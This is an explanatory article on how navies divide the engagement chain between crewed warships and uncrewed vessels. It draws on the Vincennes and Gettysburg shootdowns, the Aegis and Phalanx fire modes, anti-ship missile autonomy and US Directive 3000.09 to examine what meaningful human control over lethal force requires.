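# Robotic surrogates for crewed warships and human control over lethal force

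## What a warship does in a fight and what robots could take over

A warship finds other ships and aircraft, its crew works out which are hostile, and the captain decides whether to fire. Navies have begun to hand parts of this work to robotic surrogates, uncrewed platforms that do a sensing or firing task a crewed warship would otherwise do. Some are aircraft, and others are uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), boats or ships that operators steer from a distance or that steer themselves using software.

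The change is recent and still partial. On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel (USV). The Navy has not disclosed which vessel it was or what it carried, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, though Cao spoke of "having more guns out there". Two weeks earlier the Navy had announced contracts with three firms for 30 medium USVs at around $40 million each, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026). Britain committed £1.5 billion on 1 December to crewed warships networked with uncrewed craft. Uncrewed missile and radar platforms are among the priorities of Britain's strategy, according to Shephard's *Royal Navy explores new commercial models to accelerate autonomous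 capability* (2026).

How much human control survives such a change depends on who decides what aboard an ordinary warship.

### The engagement chain aboard a crewed ship

An attack has six steps, together called the engagement chain: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. On a large warship, most of this happens in the combat information centre (CIC), a room of displays below the bridge or deep in the hull. The watch team there uses the combat system, which consists of the computers, radars and consoles used to track contacts and control the ship's weapons.

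The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older information sheet for junior officers, describes who does what. Radar operators detect and report contacts, while electronic warfare operators listen for other people's radar emissions. A tracking supervisor oversees the sailors who follow each contact and the operator who identifies it. Their information goes to the tactical action officer (TAO), who assesses the whole picture and acts for the captain in using weapons. The captain designates every TAO in writing and usually gives that officer weapons release authority, the power to order a shot. A weapons coordinator then passes the firing order to the missile or gun team.

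Another training text, the U.S. Navy's *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, follows the chain through an imagined night watch. A cruiser is 300 nautical miles off a hostile country, and the TAO is in charge of the weapons while the captain is absent. The ship's receivers pick up a radar emission from the direction of the coast and compare it with a stored library. The TAO notifies the captain. A long-range radar finds a faint echo on the same bearing, which gives a position, and the receivers classify the emission as coming from an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. A second radar adds altitude, course and speed.

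Then the aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, a sign that a launch is imminent. The TAO determines hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. In the U.S. Navy scenario, the officer chooses a surface-to-air missile, tells the group's air defence commander, waits for the computer to report a predicted intercept point and a lock on the target, and authorises release. The next step is to assess whether the missile has destroyed the aircraft or the ship needs to fire again.

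Machines already match the emission and calculate the intercept. The officer infers an intention to attack from a change in radar mode and has the authority to act on that inference. The captain may authorise the shot at the moment of firing or much earlier, when choosing the TAO and delegating the power to shoot.

The chain can fail badly even with people at every step, as it did on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighter jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that observers aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown"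 instead of "friendly". Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and the friend-or-foe identification system had been failing for weeks. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain ordered no cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

The watch team did not know that the identification system was out of order, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had, and the Navy relieved him of command. There was human approval throughout, but the captain lacked an accurate picture of his target. Much of the information that should have given him one came over data links and from sensors outside his ship.

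### The same chain across three platforms

Greg Avicola, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has described how a navy might divide this work. In Defense One's *Uncrewed battle groups?*, he argues against putting an expensive radar from Aegis, the combat system of US destroyers and cruisers, on a $20 million robotic ship. Instead, the destroyer would keep the radar and command missiles carried by other ships. With a sensor drone flying ahead, the arrangement has three parts, and the six steps could be divided among them as follows.

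| Step | Where it happens | What the crewed ship then relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensor drone | A working link to the drone |
| Track | Drone and crewed ship's combat system | Positions fresh enough to aim at |
| Identify | Crew, using the drone's data | The quality of an image or signal nobody aboard can check directly |
| Decide | Captain or TAO | An accurate picture of target and surroundings |
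| Fire | Uncrewed missile vessel | A second link, and a vessel in working order and within range |
| Assess | Sensor drone | The drone's survival |

In this version, people on the crewed ship still make every decision to attack, but the captain now gets almost all information through links like those that failed the Gettysburg. But a drone may help by getting close enough to see what a distant radar shows only as an echo. A commander with no sailors aboard the missile vessel can also wait longer before firing to defend it.

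The US Navy has rehearsed parts of the arrangement. *Navy Presses Ahead With Unmanned Vessels* (Klare, 2021) reports that in April 2021 the destroyer Michael Monsoor oversaw two experimental USVs, two types of larger drone and groups of small ones in an exercise that included "targeting and fires". The exercise is evidence that one ship can supervise several robots in favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence of whether a ship could do so while an enemy jams the links.

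### Why navies want the split

The plainest reason to use uncrewed craft is to protect sailors. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) says they suit missions with a high risk of death, injury or capture, and long missions that would exhaust a crew. Commanders can also take risks with them that they would not take with a destroyer. The Government Accountability Office's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) links this tolerance for risk to the Navy's plan to move away from the closely knit battle groups it has used since the Second World War.

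A second hull also adds missiles. A destroyer that has emptied its launchers has to leave the fight or depend on others, so the Navy wants USVs to carry extra missiles. Spreading missiles and sensors over many vessels makes the force harder to find and to cripple with one strike. The Navy describes the danger of concentrating them on a few ships as "putting too many eggs into one basket", according to the Congressional Research Service.

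Uncrewed vessels are also meant to save money and time. They need no bunks, galley or other support for people. Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs* reports that Christopher Miller, the official in charge of the US Navy's robotic systems, told a symposium in November 2026 that a destroyer takes six to eight years to build, and promised 30 medium USVs by the end of 2028. British ministers make a similar case for replacing a planned destroyer with at least six crewed "common combat vessels" that would command uncrewed systems. They want more reach and firepower without a "proportional increase" in crew or cost, according to LBC's *Plans to replace destroyers scrapped to make way for drone hubs*.

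A $40 million USV is cheaper than a destroyer partly because it relies on a nearby ship for the expensive work of air defence, identification and command. It can supplement a destroyer, but even several of them cannot replace one.

### What could go wrong

Engineers keep a crewed ship's engines running for weeks, but a USV has nobody aboard to change a clogged filter. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 therefore requires medium and large USVs to pass a test in which their propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 continuous hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Navy may not accept delivery until its secretary certifies success. The test may take place on land, so a pass would not show how the machinery copes with a month of heavy seas.

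According to Defense One, Avicola told the audience that if a destroyer had to abandon its mission to tow a broken-down robot home, the Navy would buy no more of them for decades. He also pointed out that an enemy might feel freer to board a ship with nobody on it. He considers sensors a safer cargo than missiles for now, at least on vessels that sail alone, because losing a surveillance payload to boarders would be tolerable, while losing missiles might not be.

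The record of earlier programmes gives some support to the sceptics. GAO reported in March 2025 that the US Navy had worked on robotic systems for several decades but had limited success in making them regular purchases. It attributed much of the problem to shifting leadership and to budgets organised around traditional ships. The later order for 30 vessels answers the complaint about purchasing, but it doesn't show that the vessels, which have yet to arrive, will be reliable at sea.

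Communications pose the hardest problem for human control. "Communications will be disrupted," Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a conference in February, according to Janes (2026). In October he questioned whether the successes of uncrewed systems in Ukraine would carry over to 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, Shephard reported. Every navy that arms a USV must decide in advance what the vessel will do on lost link, when it can no longer communicate with its operators. If the vessel holds fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming, but if it continues the attack, its software is making the decision and nobody can correct it.

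### Autonomous weapons, and ships that merely steer themselves

An autonomous weapon system is any weapon, whatever its form, that can select and engage targets without further action by a person once it is activated. Anews explains that its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The pilot of a remotely operated drone, by contrast, may make all of those choices. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Air defences with autonomous modes generally run on simple fixed rules, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

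The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only targets or target groups that a person has selected. A missile that guides itself all the way to a ship is still semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship.

A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a "human on the loop" if the machine acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the communications link breaks. A missile vessel that needs approval cannot fire without its operators, but one that doesn't can keep firing after they have lost the ability to stop it.

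Steering and firing can be automated separately. The medium USVs that the US Navy ordered in September had to show in trials that they could perceive their surroundings, navigate under the international collision regulations and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. A vessel can do all of that by itself while a TAO on another ship keeps sole power to fire its missiles. Sailors can also steer a ship whose defensive guns select targets automatically.

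The two kinds of autonomy must also meet different standards. Collision rules specify when a vessel must give way, and engineers can compare its performance with that of human crews, who also make mistakes. When the carrier Truman struck a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025, the U.S. Navy concluded that the collision was avoidable and that the bridge team had failed to navigate safely. An attack raises questions of intent and law: whether the contact is a military objective, whether civilians are near it, and whether the expected harm to them is disproportionate to the military advantage. Thousands of miles without a collision are no evidence that software can answer these questions. Such a record is relevant to an attack only because a vessel's position determines what its missiles can reach.

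### Four questions about human control

Being in the loop did not give the Gettysburg's captain a sound basis for his decision. Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for more than a person at the trigger. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the demand that people have enough knowledge, enough limits on the attack and enough power to intervene for the attack to be truly theirs. Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without real awareness, exercises no substantial control.

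States dispute how much control the law requires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute worked with the Red Cross on what it would mean in practice, and SIPRI (2020) reports the results of a workshop they held together. The elements that Article 36 and the Red Cross propose come down to four questions, which apply to a ship's gun as well as to a robotic fleet:

- What does the person know about the target and its surroundings?
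- What limits on target type, area and time bind the weapon?
- Can the person still stop it?
- Who answers for the result?

For Article 36, knowledge includes the aim of the attack, the presence of civilians and how the weapon works, including the kinds of object its sensors will treat as a target. Software can weaken this knowledge while appearing to add to it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, warn that command systems which generate recommendations may leave people supervising outputs they do not adequately understand. Article 36 now goes further, and in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until international rules exist. A navy could reasonably object that a watch officer with dozens of contacts on the screen needs a machine to sort them, but this is a better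 argument for sorting contacts by machine than for firing on the result.

Limits on area and time matter because a commander can foresee less as either one grows. A weapon that searches a large area for days may meet ships that were not there when the commander approved its use. Article 36 concedes that a commander may understand a large stretch of water better than a smaller piece of ground. This applies more to open ocean than to a strait full of merchant ships and fishing boats. Time is the greater difficulty for USVs because the US Navy wants them to deploy for weeks, and an attack order based on what was known on the first day would soon be out of date. The ICRC would also restrict the situations and places in which such weapons may operate, paying particular attention to whether civilians are present.

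Stopping an attack requires a link, a mechanism that responds to it and a person who realises in time that something is wrong. The outcome of the Red Sea incident depended on the last of these. In a split force, the officer might also see the mistake but be unable to contact the vessel.

Responsibility also extends beyond the commander. Article 36 would include the people who produce and maintain the technology and those who supply the information an attack is based on. The Navy held the Gettysburg's captain responsible, but the fault in the identification system also affected other ships, and officials told TWZ that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A captain who fires a missile from an uncrewed vessel based on a drone's data will depend on even more equipment that other people built, programmed and last inspected in port.

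## Automated defences aboard crewed ships: Aegis and Phalanx

The Gettysburg's captain himself decided to fire. Crewed warships also carry weapons that can fire without a human decision at that moment, and have since 1980, when the US Navy put the first Phalanx gun aboard the carrier Coral Sea. The crew controls such a weapon mostly beforehand, by choosing what it may shoot at and when.

### How Phalanx works

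Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun on a single mount weighing about six tonnes. It is the last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's longer-range weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, evaluate, track and fire at a target, and assess the result, by itself.

One radar sweeps the area around the ship. The gun's computer measures the speed and course of each contact and discards those that are too slow or heading elsewhere. It ranks the rest by threat, largely by how soon each would arrive, and passes the most urgent to a second radar for tracking. When the target comes within range, roughly 1.5 km, the gun fires. The tracking radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. The cease-fire is also automatic, according to FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*.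 The ranking matters because the magazine empties quickly. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the rate of fire against missiles, its 1,550 rounds last about 21 seconds.

No step in this sequence identifies the object. A friendly aircraft flying fast and straight at the ship can meet the same criteria as a missile, so the crew has to keep such aircraft away or hold the gun's fire. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff, radar-reflecting material that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy. Four rounds hit the Missouri, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium.

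Sailors can leave a Phalanx gun in standby, have it prepare a shot and wait for them to press the button, or let it fire by itself. They can also combine the settings. When the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, so it could track but not shoot. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, says the newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before firing. This helps most against speedboats and helicopters, because operators have time to look at them.

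### Aegis, from manual to automatic

Aegis uses a long-range radar and missiles to cover a far larger area than Phalanx. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the US Navy's Aegis training centre, described four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people carry out each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system works out how to hit a target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only mode in which the ship fires without further approval, though the crew can still stop it.

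The automated modes depend on rules that the crew enters beforehand, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each rule sets out what Aegis should do when a contact meets certain conditions, such as limits on its speed, height, direction and distance, or its reply to the friend-or-foe system. In a hypothetical example, a captain off a hostile coast might allow automatic fire on anything that flies below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second, comes from the landward side and gives no friendly reply. The captain can write a narrower rule for a crowded strait than for open ocean, and can switch a rule off when the danger passes.

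The crew is in the loop in the first three modes and on the loop in Auto-Special. In that mode the captain has approved a description of targets rather than a specific target, and the system may fire on anything that fits the description while the rule is active. US policy exempts crew-supervised defences of this kind from the senior review required for most other autonomous weapons.

### How many seconds a crew has

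Crews accept automatic fire because of the curve of the Earth. A ship's radar cannot see a missile skimming the waves until it rises above the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which this happens is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. The square roots come from the geometry of a sphere, and the constant allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in ordinary air. For an antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the sum is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, covers that in 86 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 29.

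The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding, because its interceptor takes time to reach the target. Suppose the watch team takes 20 seconds to detect the contact, agree on what it is and fire, and the interceptor averages 900 metres a second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the radar horizon | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Distance from ship after 20 seconds | 19.7 km | 7.7 km |
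| Distance at which the interceptor meets it | 14.8 km | 3.9 km |
| Time left if the interceptor misses | 49 seconds | 4 seconds |

The crew can see that it has missed the slower missile and fire again, but it gets only one attempt at the faster one. Once the faster missile is within range of Phalanx, less than two seconds remain. That is too little time for anyone to usefully approve a shot, so a captain who wants the gun to work has to authorise it in advance.

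Raising the antenna from 16 to 30 metres would add only about 20 seconds of warning against the slower missile and seven against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which would give the ship 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile if the data link kept working. The formula assumes normal weather. Layers of air over warm water can trap radar waves and carry them far beyond the horizon, as they did in the Strait of Hormuz on the day of the Vincennes shooting.

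The attack on the US frigate Stark shows what can happen when a crew does not authorise its defences in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun in standby, and it did not fire.

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away in the Red Sea. US officials told CNN that destroyers had generally stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a mile in about five seconds. CNN did not report which mode the gun was in, so its account doesn't show whether a sailor fired it or it fired automatically. In either case, someone had made the gun ready before the missile came that close.

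### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

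Aegis worked as designed, and the ship's computers recorded what its sensors measured. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away and showed it climbing continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The aircraft was flying at about 380 knots inside its assigned airway, and its transponder was sending a civilian code.

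The watch team mistakenly believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at the ship. An operator had selected the aircraft on his console soon after take-off, but the device he used to query its identity did not follow the selected track automatically. It stayed set to the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds and picked up one momentary signal. Investigators thought that the unusual air layer had probably carried this signal out to sea from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Because of that signal, the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display in front of the captain.

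When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over an internal circuit that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Investigators suggested that he might have confused the columns for range and altitude, or that listeners had taken his range reports for altitudes. Navy medical officers who examined the case described "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. The captain's air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a readout in front of him but passed on the false report without looking, and the large display could not show altitude.

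The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, and a sailor at a missile console pressed the button that authorised launch. Rogers's superior had agreed that he could engage at 20 nautical miles after warning the aircraft, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He decided to fire when it was about ten miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of a threat. An officer had called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers had raised his hand to acknowledge it.

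Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the mistaken report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered that unlikely. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have faced an aircraft marked "unidentified assumed hostile" that was closing on his ship and ignoring warnings.

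Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it traces the problem to an earlier human decision. Standing guidance labelled every track that originated in Iran "assumed enemy", so the pilot of an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas had to show that it was harmless and had few ways to do so. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

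Mistaken beliefs about the airliner's flight also persisted after the engagement. A supervisor aboard the Vincennes remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after being hit. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. The recordings showed that he was wrong on both points. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but it promised to modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

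### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

On the Gettysburg in December 2024, much of the data was unreliable. TWZ reported that the cruiser's friend-or-foe system was producing out-of-date returns and failing to match replies with the tracks on the screen. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

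The watch team saw the jets only as unknown contacts and took them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. It had reason to expect missiles because the strike group had already shot down two that night, along with two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

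The captain decided to engage, and the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. But Air Force Times reports that, at about the time of the shooting, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an enemy missile. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for failing to speak up and for relying too much on the ship's technology. Such overreliance is called automation bias, and experiments have produced it too. Telling crews to trust their screens less is a poor remedy, because on the Vincennes the screens were right. A watch officer needs time to compare instruments and needs to know which ones are working, which the Gettysburg's watch did not know.

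The Navy also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The 2025 investigation judged the Gettysburg captain's decision on all the information available to him and his crew, and found it "neither reasonable nor prudent". If Fogarty had applied the later standard, the correct altitude on the adviser's readout would have counted against Rogers. The choice of standard will matter even more for captains who rely on distant drones.

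### What people aboard add

These two shootings show that a captain's presence does not guarantee sound control, as some defenders of the crewed ship assume it does. In both, trained people aboard had displays in front of them and the authority to wait, yet they decided to attack aircraft that posed no threat.

Automatic fire would not necessarily have done better. Aegis could measure the Airbus's height, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. If the Vincennes had been set to fire automatically on any assumed enemy that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner earlier, at the point where Rogers held back. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared the airliner, but an attacker could then have imitated one. Iranian military aircraft had already used civilian codes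 and airways. On the Gettysburg, a rule that spared only aircraft giving a friendly reply could have led to the same shots.

People may also prevent errors that go unrecorded, because investigations follow disasters and an officer's correct decision to wait rarely leads to one. The Vincennes file contains some evidence of such decisions. The captain of the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, citing its course, the lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew had taken it for a routine pilgrim flight. But his decision was easier than Rogers's, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

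In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week. In routine operations, crews evidently identified most civilian aircraft without challenging them. Many of those flights were high and easy to recognise, however, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well crews could identify low aircraft climbing out of an airfield shared by military and civilian traffic.

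Even a warship's challenge to an aircraft could cause harm. On 8 June 1988 a British Airways flight approaching Dubai obeyed an order from the US frigate Halyburton to turn and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. A navy would have to review recordings of uneventful watches to find out how often crews prevent a wrongful shot and how often they nearly fire one.

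## From guided missiles to autonomous weapons: where the line falls

A captain who sets Aegis to automatic fire approves a description of targets, which the system applies near the ship while the crew watches. Some anti-ship missiles also select their targets after a person has fired them, but they do so beyond the horizon, often where nobody can see or stop them. Navies accepted these weapons long before they planned to arm USVs. Whether an armed USV would be something new depends on how much target selection these older weapons already automate.

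### What a person chooses and what is left to the weapon

The crew of a US Navy helicopter can hold a laser beam on a boat while a Hellfire missile homes on the reflected light. The missile's guidance system controls only its steering. The crew picks the boat, watches it until impact and can swing the beam away if the boat turns out to be a fishing vessel.

The Harpoon, an anti-ship missile in US service since 1977, leaves more to the machine. The crew enters a position, which may be more than 60 nautical miles away, and the missile flies towards it without further guidance from the crew. Near that point it switches on its radar, searches the water ahead and homes on a ship. A crew that knows the target's position well can keep the search area small. A crew that knows only the direction can set the radar to switch on early and sweep a wide arc. In both cases the crew intends to hit a particular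 ship, but the missile homes on a radar echo from the area where the crew expected that ship to be.

In December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon missile with a dummy warhead during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile homed in on the radar echo of the wrong ship, the Jagvivek, an Indian merchant vessel that had strayed into the test range. It hit the ship and killed one sailor.

An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s and withdrew in the early 1990s, had a range of about 250 nautical miles. A Soviet warship could move a long way during the missile's flight, so on arrival the missile flew a search pattern, using a radar similar to the Harpoon's. Scharre's *Army of None* calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, although the Navy never fired one in combat.

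LRASM, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Navy and Air Force, searches more selectively than Harpoon. Operators choose a ship before launch. The missile detects radar emissions, compares infrared images with stored data, and can change its route to avoid defences. Lockheed Martin claims that it can pick its intended ship out of a group, but there is little public evidence of how well it does so among merchant ships or decoys. If the claim is right, more sophisticated software has narrowed the range of targets the weapon will attack, because a Harpoon will home in on many radar echoes that LRASM should reject.

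The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area looking for a target and then dives on it. Its operators choose the area and the kinds of radar emission it should look for, but they may not know of any particular radar when they launch it. The Harpy can circle for more than two hours, and it attacks a radar whose emissions match. An ordinary radar-hunting missile also homes on emissions, but it flies for only a few minutes, and a pilot usually fires it at a radar that someone has already detected.

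The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy kept in service during the later Cold War, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. It detected submarines by sound and released the torpedo when one came close, but did not respond to surface ships. The people who laid the mine chose its location and the type of target, and they left before it fired.

| Weapon | What a person chose | What was left to the weapon | Time spent searching |
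|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided Hellfire | One vessel, watched until impact | How to steer | None |
| Harpoon | A ship and an area in which to look for it | Which echo in that area to hit | Minutes at most |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | A distant ship or group and a larger search area | Which ship in that area to hit | Minutes |
| LRASM | A particular ship | Which vessel matches it, and the route | Minutes |
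| Harpy | An area and kinds of radar | Which radar to hit, and when | Hours |
| CAPTOR | A place, and submarines as a class | Which submarine to hit, and when | Weeks or months |

The order depends little on how sophisticated the machine is. CAPTOR had Cold War electronics, yet it could attack a submarine that had not left port when the mine was laid.

### How a sensor drone can narrow the choice

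Suppose a missile flies at 500 knots towards a warship 250 nautical miles away. It needs 30 minutes. The warship can do 25 knots, so by the time the missile arrives it may be up to 12.5 nautical miles from where it was at launch, in any direction. The area in which it could be is a circle:

π × 12.5² ≈ 490 square nautical miles.

In general the area is π(vt)², where v is the target's speed and t is the age of its last known position. Because t is squared, doubling that age quadruples the area.

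| Last known position | How far the target may have moved | Area it may be in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes before launch | 16.7 nautical miles | 873 square nautical miles |
| At launch | 12.5 nautical miles | 491 square nautical miles |
| 10 minutes before arrival | 4.2 nautical miles | 55 square nautical miles |
| 2 minutes before arrival | 0.8 nautical miles | 2.2 square nautical miles |

These areas matter because other vessels may be in them. Suppose a stretch of sea has, on average, one other vessel in every 100 square nautical miles. A missile that relies on the target's position at launch may find about five vessels besides its target. If a drone updates that position two minutes before the missile arrives, the missile would find another vessel about one time in fifty. Real traffic bunches together in shipping lanes, so both numbers could be much higher in a busy strait.

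The full circle is a worst case. A ship rarely reverses course right after a missile launch it doesn't know about, and a firing crew that knows the target's heading can rule out most of the circle. A missile flying at 1,500 knots arrives in ten minutes, which reduces the area to 55 square nautical miles even without a drone. But for the subsonic missiles that navies already own, a recent sighting reduces the area most. Adding a drone to provide that sighting can therefore leave less of the targeting to the weapon.

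The drone's updates help only if the missile can receive them in flight, which early Harpoons could not, and if the link to it survives. The drone must also be following the right ship. If its operators mistook a tanker for a warship half an hour ago, the update will guide the missile to the tanker unless somebody checks the pictures again and catches the mistake. The navy also has to decide beforehand whether a missile that receives no update should search the whole 490 square nautical miles or fly into the sea.

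### How US policy sorts these weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what a person has selected. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", which the glossary illustrates with a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. The three frigates that left a certain port this morning are therefore a target group, but all frigates of that design are not, because a general class or type of target does not count.

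The Department of Defense treats missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets will be within the seeker's view when it switches on. A Harpoon fired at a target's recently reported position in otherwise empty water easily meets this condition, but one fired along a bearing in the hope of hitting whichever warship is out there does not.

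The directive gives no figure for that probability. A crew with old information might do its best and still leave the missile 490 square nautical miles to search. But as drones become cheap, it gets harder to argue that a crew has maximised that probability if it could have had an update and did not ask for one.

LRASM is semi-autonomous as long as a person picks the ship and the missile looks only for that ship. Harpy is autonomous when its operators send it after any radar of a given type. The directive does not cover the weapons at the two ends of the table. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, a category in which it includes laser-guided ones. It also excludes mines, so it would not govern CAPTOR, even though CAPTOR would meet its definition of an autonomous weapon.

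### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule of US policy is that designers must allow a weapon's commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The policy's glossary does not define "appropriate", and nothing in its text requires a human in the loop to approve each attack, though officials often talk as if it did.

The directive's loose wording is defensible because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, the place and the time available. Phalanx would be useless against a fast missile if a person had to approve every shot, but if supervision were always enough, a navy could fire missiles at a list of ship types and merely watch. However, the loose wording means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon breaks the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical,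 legal and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or prompt an operator for more input. Controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and let trained operators switch functions off. Testing must include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

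The rule on time and area is probably the most useful for a USV, because it could stop the vessel from acting on an outdated order. But the commander sets the limits, so an order covering a whole sea for a month would satisfy the wording of the rule if the commander intended that.

The directive's definition of failure also includes jamming, decoys and human error. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Pentagon notes that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

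### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

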